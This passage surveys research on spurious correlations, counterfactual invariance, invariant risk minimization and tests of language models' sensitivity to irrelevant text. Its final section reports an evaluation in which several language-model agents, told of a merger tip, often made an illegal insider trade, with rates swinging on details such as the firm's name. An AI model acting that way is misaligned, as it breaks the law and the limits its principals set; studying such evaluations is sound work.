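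The two conditions usually conflict. The cow and camel photographs are an example if the animal is treated as the cause of the picture. Model A, which recognizes the animal with 95% accuracy, answers "cow" for 90.5% of the photographs on grass and 9.5% of those on sand, because most of the animals on grass are cows. It therefore violates f(X) ⊥ Z even though it ignores the background, and enforcing that condition would penalize it for correct answers. It satisfies the condition given Y, since it answers "cow" for 95% of cows and 5% of camels on either background.

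### Turning the condition into a penalty

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that a program can estimate from samples. With a binary spurious feature and a binary label, the penalties are

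marginal: MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1))

conditional: the sum over y = 0, 1 of MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=y))

The marginal penalty suits the helpfulness task, and the conditional penalty suits the star ratings. Both require a record of Z for each training example, or a stand-in such as the star rating for sentiment, but no edited examples. The developer also has to know the causal structure, which may be impossible to infer from the data alone.

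### Performance on shifted data

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution still has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor after the distribution shifts. They consider shifts that change the non-causal association between Y and Z but leave the causal relationships and the overall share of each label fixed. The result holds for squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

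When the label causes the text, the shift doesn't change how common each label is or how the label produces the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction from that part is therefore the same before and after the shift. When the text causes the label, the theorem needs more assumptions. The association must be purely spurious and come from selection alone or from confounding alone. If it comes from confounding, the effects of the text and the confounder on the label must also add together without interacting.

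This guarantee applies only to comparisons among invariant predictors, and a predictor that uses Z may beat all of them on every distribution. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and the only input is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. An input of 1 means that the label Y is 1, whatever the correlation between Y and Z. But changing Z can change the input, so an invariant predictor must ignore the input and give the same answer every time.

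They prove that the invariant predictor is the best worst-case choice if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. Under these conditions, any predictor that gains from Z when the correlation runs one way loses when it runs the other way, and one of the permitted shifts reverses the correlation.

### Tests of the penalties

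Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a 2018 language model that they fine-tuned to classify text. In one experiment, it predicted whether an Amazon clothing review had a high or low rating. They planted a spurious feature by adding one of two suffixes to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyyy" in others. They then sampled the reviews so that the suffix agreed with the label 30% of the time, which let a model reach 70% accuracy by predicting the opposite of what the suffix indicated.

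The flip rate was measured by swapping the suffixes. In this task the label causes the text, and the conditional penalty is the one that matches this causal structure. It reduced the flip rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy on data like the training data. The marginal penalty reduced the flip rate to 2.8% at best, and strong versions severely damaged accuracy.

They then used sentiment as the spurious feature in unaltered reviews, and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, and the other was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the label causes the text. In both tasks, the matching penalty made predicted probabilities less sensitive to the swaps. On the clothing-tag task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty.

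Results on shifted data followed the same pattern. Sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time in training. When Veitch and colleagues raised the agreement to 80% in the test data, the unpenalized helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty held up better under such shifts, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data because they no longer used sentiment.

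In the third dataset, MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Second sentences that contain a negation such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every input and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero, the same as for model C, which always answers "cow".

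### Why independence does not limit flips

The penalties enforce an independence condition that follows from invariance. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy this condition without being invariant, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how far from invariant such a model can be. The paper's simplest case has a binary spurious feature Z and a binary outcome, which can be a model's prediction. For each example, the outcome must respond to Z in one of four ways. The table gives the share of examples of each kind when the prediction is 1 half the time for either value of Z, which makes the prediction independent of Z.

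| Response to Z | Prediction if Z = 0 | Prediction if Z = 1 | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | λ |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | λ |
| Copies Z | 0 | 1 | ½ − λ |
| Reverses Z | 1 | 0 | ½ − λ |

Here λ is an unknown between 0 and ½, not the strength of a penalty. The share of examples with prediction 1 is λ + (½ − λ) = ½ whether Z is 0 or 1, so the observed data are identical for every value of λ. The flip rate is the share of examples whose prediction copies or reverses Z, which is 1 − 2λ. It can be anything from 0%, when λ is ½, to 100%, when λ is 0.

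A model with a 100% flip rate is easy to construct. Suppose reviews are equally likely to have an odd or even number of words, whatever their suffix. The model predicts 1 if the suffix is "xxxxx" and the number is even, or if the suffix is "yyyyy" and the number is odd. It predicts 1 for half the reviews with each suffix, so it passes a test of independence, but swapping the suffix always reverses its prediction.

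Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions is enough to bound how often a binary prediction would flip. They also prove that, among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the conditions, exactly invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost never be invariant. The second result matters less in practice, because a model that flips on one example in a million also fails to be exactly invariant.

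Fawkes and Evans show that if the conditioning variables account for all the non-causal association between Z and the prediction, independence given those variables is equivalent to a distributional form of invariance. Changing Z could still flip individual predictions, but flips in one direction would balance flips in the other, leaving the overall proportions of predictions unchanged.

The four response types also show that independence can limit flips when combined with accuracy. If the prediction is 1 with probability q for either value of Z, the predictions must copy Z on the same share of examples as they reverse it, and neither share can exceed the smaller of q and 1 − q. The flip rate is therefore at most twice that smaller number, which is 100% when q is 0.5 but only 10% when q is 0.95. The conditional penalty compares predictions within each label, where an accurate model gives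 mostly one answer. A model that is 95% accurate on each label and has exactly independent predictions within each label could flip on at most 10% of examples, provided that Z is unrelated to the rest of the input once the label is known. This holds in the planted-suffix experiment because the suffixes were assigned at random before the sampling by label. It may fail for sentiment, which is related to much else in a review.

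A developer can therefore use the penalty to train a model but not to prove that the model ignores the feature. The 1.4% flip rate is convincing because Veitch and colleagues measured it by editing the reviews.

### The link to counterfactual fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same had the person's attribute been different. The independence conditions are also established definitions of fairness. The marginal condition is demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of decisions in each group. The conditional one is equalized odds, which requires the same distribution across groups among people with the same true outcome. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other depending on the causal structure,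 but they leave open whether a decision-maker should use the causal structure to choose between them.

Fawkes and Evans find that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only inputs that Z doesn't causally affect. Many researchers argue that race or sex affects almost everything in a person's record. If it affects every input, the only counterfactually fair rule is almost always to make the same decision about everyone. In the exceptions, an affected input still contains a part that Z doesn't change. In one of the paper's examples, changing Z adds exactly 2 to a number, so whether the number is odd or even stays the same. The planted suffix is a favourable case because it doesn't change any other word.

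### Invariant risk minimization

Veitch and colleagues' method works with a single dataset, but someone has to identify and record the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not need that record. It uses training data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and looks for relationships that hold in all of them. If 80% of cows stand in green pasture in one country and 90% in another, the link between pasture and "cow" varies, unlike the link between a cow's shape and "cow".

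IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which transforms the input, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from the transformed input. It minimizes the total loss over the environments while requiring that the same w be the best classifier on Φ in each one. A representation that includes the pasture fails this requirement because the best weight on pasture differs between the two countries.

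Solving this problem exactly means solving one optimization inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues also give a practical version called IRMv1. It fixes w at the number 1 and minimizes

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a common factor, slightly above or below 1, would not reduce the loss there.

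*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested IRMv1 on telling coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. 25% of the labels were flipped, so a model using shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that saw only grey digits scored 73.0% on the test. On i.i.d. data, IRMv1 would appear almost 17 percentage points less accurate than standard training.

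### Limits of the guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear representations, invariance across the training environments can extend to all environments if there are enough training environments and they differ sufficiently. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a model of classification with Gaussian features, the training environments must outnumber the dimensions of the spurious features. Otherwise, the solution to the IRM problem relies on spurious features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have lower training loss than the best invariant one. Developers rarely have enough environments to meet this condition for images, which may have thousands of spurious dimensions.

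For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some solution is almost optimal under the penalized objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training environments, yet fails elsewhere. In an environment far enough from those, it makes nearly the same predictions as a model from standard training, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. They don't prove that training will find this solution.

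*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can also fail in a problem with just two inputs. The label and both inputs are each 1 or −1. The core input equals the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the spurious input equals the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The best invariant predictor outputs 0.8 times the core input.

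With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment if the average of f² equals the average of f·Y, where f is the predictor's output and Y is the label. The invariant predictor satisfies this. So does a predictor that outputs 0.956 when both inputs are 1 and 0.294 when the core input is 1 and the spurious input is −1, with the signs reversed in the opposite cases. The second predictor uses the spurious input and has lower training loss, so training with a strictly enforced penalty selects it. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because both averages change linearly with how often the spurious input matches the label, so a predictor with zero penalty in two environments has zero penalty in all of them.

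When the spurious input matches the label only 10% of the time, the invariant predictor's loss is still 0.18, compared with 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for the IRMv1 solution. All three give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so the higher losses reflect differences in confidence, not accuracy. Kamath and colleagues also warn that the method is very fragile when it estimates invariance from a finite sample.

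### A test of IRM on text

Experiments on real tasks have given mixed results. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report favourable ones in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained linear classifiers on the outputs of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and kept DistilBERT's weights fixed. They created spurious correlations in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that depended on a hidden factor that also influenced the label, and selecting examples so that a feature such as text length matched the label. They applied each method to Amazon book reviews, news articles and film plots, with two training environments and a test set in which the correlation was reversed.

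IRM was more accurate than standard training on all nine reversed test sets, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but less accurate in all nine cases on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The largest gain was on film plots with inserted words that depended on the label. There, standard training's accuracy fell from 81.2% on familiar data to 14.7% after the reversal, while IRM's fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. A method like IRM should gain most when the reversal is complete, as it was here. The evidence on hidden factors is also less consistent than these results suggest. In the researchers' search for a good penalty strength, standard training scored higher than IRM in every setting with hidden factors.

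Grunenwald and colleagues also used a natural correlation, between gender and profession in a collection of biographies. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Average test accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.35% with standard training and 78.78% with IRM. The researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender competitive with the text about the work, so the comparison probably overstates how much the classifier would rely on gender in clean data.

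A third experiment shows how a strong penalty can overcorrect. The researchers put Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. With standard training, accuracy fell from 75.9% on unedited reviews to 57.4% when the name contradicted the rating. With a strong IRM penalty, it fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but the classifier still responded to the names. The misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5.1, so the response to the names had reversed on positive reviews. A weaker penalty gave slightly better overall accuracy than standard training (74.5% against 73.9%) but left most of the sensitivity to the names.

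These tests depended on environments designed to differ in the right way. If the correlation is equally strong in every environment, IRM has no variation to detect and behaves like standard training. If the label causes the text and the share of each label varies between environments, the best predictor varies too, and forcing it to be constant does harm. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the shares fixed. They also note that earlier work on naturally occurring shifts found no consistent advantage for IRM, and that language models trained in full might behave differently from a linear classifier.

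### When the computation is too hard

Even if the data are sufficient to identify the core features, finding them may take too long. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which a single hidden combination of a few inputs predicts the label. Another input is spuriously correlated with the label, and the strength of that correlation differs between environments. An exhaustive search can find the right combination by scoring every candidate on how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty for varying between environments. The number of examples this search needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but its running time grows exponentially.

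Zhou and colleagues prove that any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to the right combination would also recover a sparse predictive pattern hidden in many variables, a problem they assume to be hard. Their assumption resembles established ones in complexity theory, but they don't derive it from those. The theorem also concerns specially constructed cases, in which the spurious input is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. Finding the core feature is hard in these cases, and would be just as hard if the spurious input were removed.

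Their statistical results have more direct practical use. In a linear model where environments differ only in how the spurious features follow the label, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of core dimensions, E the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the spurious features' behaviour differs between them. The formula assumes that every spurious dimension varies. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. If the environments don't differ at all, no amount of data is enough.

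In synthetic tests, a fast method identified 20% of the core features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which efficient methods work. One is that simple correlations with the label vary between environments for the spurious features but stay stable for the core ones. They place Waterbirds close to this easy case. When all the training environments shared a strong background bias, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68% for standard training and 74% for IRM. Without that shared bias, the figures were 84% and 86%, so removing it helped both methods more than switching from standard training to IRM did.

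## Tests of whether models keep their answers when irrelevant text changes

A tester can measure a finished model's robustness by changing irrelevant text in questions with known answers, without knowing the model's training data or the causal structure of the task. The tester learns how sensitive the model is to these changes, but not which part of its training made it so.

### Adding meaningless text

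Zhang and colleagues made their pseudo-words from three to eight random letters, discarding any that were recognizable English words. They joined these into ten passages and placed each passage in turn before every question. Each passage was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text that a language model processes as one unit). The passages contain no evidence about the answer and no cue such as a user's guess.

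The researchers used 190 questions from the GPQA benchmark (graduate-level science) and 500 from each of three others: MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they collected 20 answers per question in each condition, asking it 20 times without a passage and twice with each of the ten passages.

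Let sᵢ₀ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly with no added text, and sᵢⱼ its chance with passage j. The average change for that question is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + … + sᵢ₁₀)/10 − sᵢ₀

Zhang and colleagues define two scores over the N questions:

instability = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δᵢ over the tenth of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

Because the first score uses absolute values, gains on some questions don't cancel losses on others, as they do in average accuracy. Some cancelling remains within each question, because Δᵢ is an average over ten passages. If half the passages help and the other half hurt equally, the question adds nothing to the score. Instability therefore understates, if anything, how much a single passage changes a model's chance of answering correctly.

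Twenty answers to a question give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of getting it right. A model with a 50% chance could easily get 8 right in one condition and 12 in the other, an apparent change of 20 percentage points. To estimate this noise, the researchers resampled the answers given without a passage, treated them as if they came from both conditions, and computed the same two scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the measured scores. On MMLU-Pro, the correction lowered GPT-5.5's instability from 4.6% to 2.4% and its worst-tail degradation from 20.6 points to 10.0. The second correction is larger because choosing the worst tenth of questions also favors those where the model did badly by chance. As a check, the researchers used some answers to choose the worst questions and others to measure the loss, which gave 12.0 points.

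The results on GPQA include the most extreme values for both scores:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6% | 22.7 |
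| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2 |

(The noise correction explains how gpt-oss-120b's instability can be smaller than its change in accuracy.)

GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Mistral Large 3's average accuracy on GPQA fell by only 3.0 points, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 53.2 points. Average accuracy changed more for some other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

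One MMLU-Pro question asks for 22 / 2 + 9. GPT-5.4 first chose 19 with or without an irrelevant passage in the prompt. It then calculated 20 and corrected itself when there was no passage, but when there was one, it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19. Calculation errors like this made up 62% of the new errors in a sample from the MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, one model's changes had an average correlation of 0.00 with another's. The lists of each model's worst-affected questions overlapped by 9%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because two halves of the same model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. A developer therefore can't use one model's list of fragile questions to protect another model. A question's ambiguity didn't predict the effect.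 A model's own uncertainty about a question modestly predicted the size of the change, but not its direction.

Meaningless strings are an artificial test, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random real tokens, unrelated web pages, and earlier questions with their answers. All of these changed GPT-5.4's results, and the earlier questions caused the most instability. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words changed the results, though longer passages usually had a larger effect and affected different questions.

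### The effect of reasoning

Most of the models in these tests had reasoning turned off, and the two that always reason used their lowest setting, so the results describe models answering quickly. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%, and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA, worst-tail degradation fell less, from 11.8 points to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning helps a model correct a sum more than it helps it recover a forgotten fact.

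Turning on low reasoning effort also made GPT-5.4 much more stable. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

### Changing the wording of the question

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions themselves. They introduced typos, deleted common words, inserted spaces, paraphrased questions and added text such as a persona for the model to adopt. They applied these edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model gets right, then

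Var(Y) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of pᵢ reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reflects sensitivity to wording, and is zero if, for each question, the model gets every version right or every version wrong.

Suppose a model answers two versions of each of 100 questions. It gets both versions right for 80 questions, both wrong for 10, and only one right for the other 10. The total variance in correctness is 0.1275, of which 0.025, or about 20%, comes from wording. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models they tested, and more than about 25% in Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.

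A model that rarely flips can still have a high wording share. A better model that gets 98 questions right in both versions and 2 right in only one flips on 2% of questions instead of 10%, but its wording share is 51% because there is little other variation left. The split also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This holds by design for the open-weight models, which were scored from their answer probabilities, but any randomness in GPT-5's answers would count as sensitivity to wording.

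The changes in accuracy are easier to interpret:

| Edit | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Typos | −4.3 points | −9.3 points |
| Common words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Extra spaces between words | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Paraphrases (average) | −0.1 | −5.0 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt (average) | +0.2 | 0.0 |
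| Average over all edits | −1.5 | −4.0 |

GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, and both models were prompted to give only the letter of their answer. In a separate test with the most damaging word-level edits, letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger effect with meaningless passages. One difference is that the word-level edits change the question the model reasons from. A GPT-5 judge also rated Claude's reasoning lower on the edited questions.

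A single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure doesn't include Claude or GPT-5. Without worked examples in the prompt, three of the six models had average accuracies between 46.9% and 48.7%, so even a small change could reorder them.

### Whether typos are irrelevant

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same, and they kept typos out of equations. But a typo in an important word may still damage a core feature by making the evidence harder to read, even if the correct answer doesn't change. A model that loses accuracy on misspelled questions may do so simply because it has less information.

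Deleting common words is even riskier, because some lists of such words include "not". To check whether the edits preserved meaning, the researchers compared numerical representations of the original and edited questions and found an average similarity of 0.962. This is weak evidence, since an edit can reverse a question's meaning while leaving nearly all of its words in place.

In a test of increasing damage on two smaller models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew, whereas adding spaces or new lines around the prompt had an irregular effect. This is consistent with a loss of information, but lost information can't explain every result in the table. Extra spaces leave all the words intact, yet Claude lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 4.5 when they were added. GPT-5 also lost 5.0 points on paraphrases, but Claude was barely affected by them, which suggests that they were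 still answerable.

Blank space or quotation marks around a prompt are more clearly irrelevant than a typo, and adding them barely changed the average scores of Claude and GPT-5, though individual answers may still have changed. Smaller models were less stable. Qwen3-4B lost 12.8 points when new lines surrounded a prompt that included worked examples.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model can keep its answers by failing to read the prompt carefully. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested for this in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* with 50 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They used three kinds of edits, which deleted more and more of the problem description, swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", or replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms. They applied up to ten cumulative edits of each kind and collected 11,853 programs from six models,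 including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ismailov and Asanova ran every program on the tests for the original problem. When the prompt kept the function's original name, about 85% of programs passed, even with most of the description gone. The remaining text was often too little to specify the task, so the high pass rate doesn't by itself show robustness. The models could apparently recognize a familiar exercise from its name and reproduce the usual solution. When they replaced the name with a neutral one, the pass rate fell to 65%.

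After pivotal words were swapped, 46% of programs still passed the original tests, so many of them probably solved the original problem instead of the changed one. With a neutral function name, 34% did. Models with extra reasoning did no better. They passed the original tests 1.6 points more often after these swaps (not statistically significant) and 4.0 points more often after the changes to technical terms (statistically significant).

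These percentages don't measure how often models adapted correctly to the edits. A program that fails the original tests may solve the new problem, or it may be wrong, as 8–15% of programs were before any edit. Some edits may have left the original tests valid, in which case passing them was correct. An edited prompt that kept the original function name could also contradict itself, for example by asking for a minimum in a function named for a maximum. Tests written for each edited problem would remove much of this uncertainty.

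Even so, the experiment shows why a test of selectivity needs relevant edits, which should change the answer, as well as irrelevant ones, which shouldn't. Suppose one model never changes its answer, while another changes it after 2% of irrelevant edits and 90% of relevant ones. A test of stability alone would favor the first model, even though it fails the relevant edits of every task it originally got right. A simple measure of selectivity is the rate of change after relevant edits minus the rate after irrelevant ones, which is 0 for the first model and 88 points for the second. The answers to relevant edits must also be checked for correctness, because a model can change its answer and still be wrong.

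### Finding features to test

All these tests begin with a person deciding what to edit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates part of that choice for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether two sentences share more than half their words. The method keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then tests whether a trained classifier uses them.

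For that test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and another language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern then falls significantly and by a large enough amount, the pattern counts as one the classifier relies on. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

On MNLI's sentence pairs, the method selected ten of 625 candidates. The tests confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a successor with stronger pretraining. For example, removing a pattern of shared words lowered the predicted probability of "entailment" by about 15 points.

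The tests did not confirm that either model relies on the pattern most strongly associated with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model need not rely on a correlation in the data. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, well above their minimum of 3, so the result must have failed the test of statistical significance. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and a larger sample might have confirmed that the models rely on it.

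For sentiment, the method found patterns such as the presence of "awesome" or "worst". None of the 13 testable patterns was confirmed, and the average shifts were below 1 point. Positive and negative words are legitimate evidence of sentiment, and a rewrite that keeps the sentiment has to express it another way.

The method doesn't determine which features are spurious. On a dataset of online comments, it found that mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation influenced predictions of toxicity. But the largest effect, about 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot", which are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. The rewrites could also remove several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of one pattern. And the method can only find patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes differences in topic or style.

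### Whether accuracy brings robustness anyway

The main argument against a separate training goal is that better models may become robust without one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, provide the best-known evidence. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared their accuracy on i.i.d. test data with their accuracy after a distribution shift. The results often fell close to a line of the form

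Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.5% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or number of examples moved it along the line instead of away from it. If this held for every shift, a developer could improve robustness simply by improving i.i.d. accuracy.

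The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data doesn't hold for every shift. In a dataset of tissue images for detecting cancer, stains and imaging methods differ between hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the relationship. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, a linear fit explained 88% of the variation among pretrained models but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

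Some of the closest linear fits between accuracy on the original and new test sets came from new sets whose makers had copied the original procedure. These sets probably preserve many of the original links between backgrounds and labels, so a model can keep using them. The tissue images are closer to a test of irrelevant features, and for them i.i.d. accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy poorly. Even a perfect linear fit would not imply a low flip rate, because it relates average accuracies on two sets of different images.

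Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) test reliance on spurious features more directly in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. For 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they gathered images that contain a spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. The score for the hummingbird class is the chance that a classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of only the feeder. They average the scores over all 100 classes, and a perfect score is 1.

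More accurate models tended to score higher. A classifier with 81.1% accuracy scored 0.850, while one with 89.8% scored 0.919. One exception was ResNet101, which was more accurate than the smaller ResNet50 (82.8% against 81.2%) but scored lower (0.748 against 0.851). Pretraining one architecture on a larger version of ImageNet raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 86.0% and its score from 0.850 to 0.917. The larger dataset has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, so the model was directly trained to tell them apart from the objects. Those labels, rather than higher accuracy itself, may explain the gain in robustness.

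A better model can also be more robust to one spurious feature but not to another. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on a test where shared words point to the wrong answer, compared with about 52% for BERT. But on the online comments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, below BERT's 59.0%.

Results for language models are similarly mixed. Across the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and instability is −0.83 on GPQA, −0.17 on MMLU-Pro and +0.17 on SimpleQA. These values are imprecise with only eight models, but they don't show that more accurate models are consistently more stable. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, was the most consistently stable of those without reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4 (80.2% against 81.2%), but its worst-tail degradation was less than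 half as large (10.0 points against 26.2).

Training can also raise accuracy and instability together. Zhang and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release intermediate versions, and found that it became more sensitive to meaningless text as its accuracy rose during pretraining. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. But later training on example responses made Olmo 3 much less stable while changing its accuracy only modestly. In Gemma 4 12B, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant raised accuracy on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised worst-tail degradation from 24.5 points to 40.7.

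## Tests of whether conduct and advice depend on irrelevant details

When a language model acts as an agent or gives advice, there is often no answer key, for example for who was to blame in a family quarrel or whether an applicant deserves an interview. A tester then can't measure average accuracy, but can still measure a flip rate. If the model's behaviour varies from run to run, the tester can compare how often it does something, such as break a rule, under different versions of the prompt.

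### An insider-trading scenario

In 2024, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which a language model trades stocks for a firm facing bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading. The model can then hold the stock or make the illegal trade.

A later experiment tested how far the choice depends on superficial details. The experimenters wrote 36 versions of the same dilemma, changing names, sentence structure, punctuation or formatting, or rewording the whole text. They ran each version 300 times on seven models. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b consistently refused to trade. The other four, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B, often broke the law, at widely varying rates. For three of them, the rate rose from 0% on one version to between 70% and 88%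 on another.

Even the firm's name changed how often Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade. It did so in 43.0% of trials when it worked for "Meridian Partners", 53.0% for "Granite Capital", 77.3% for "WhiteStone Inc" and 88.3% for "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 trials, chance moves a measured rate by only about 6 percentage points either way, so it can't explain a gap of 45 points. The results also varied far less across six runs of the original text than they did between variants.

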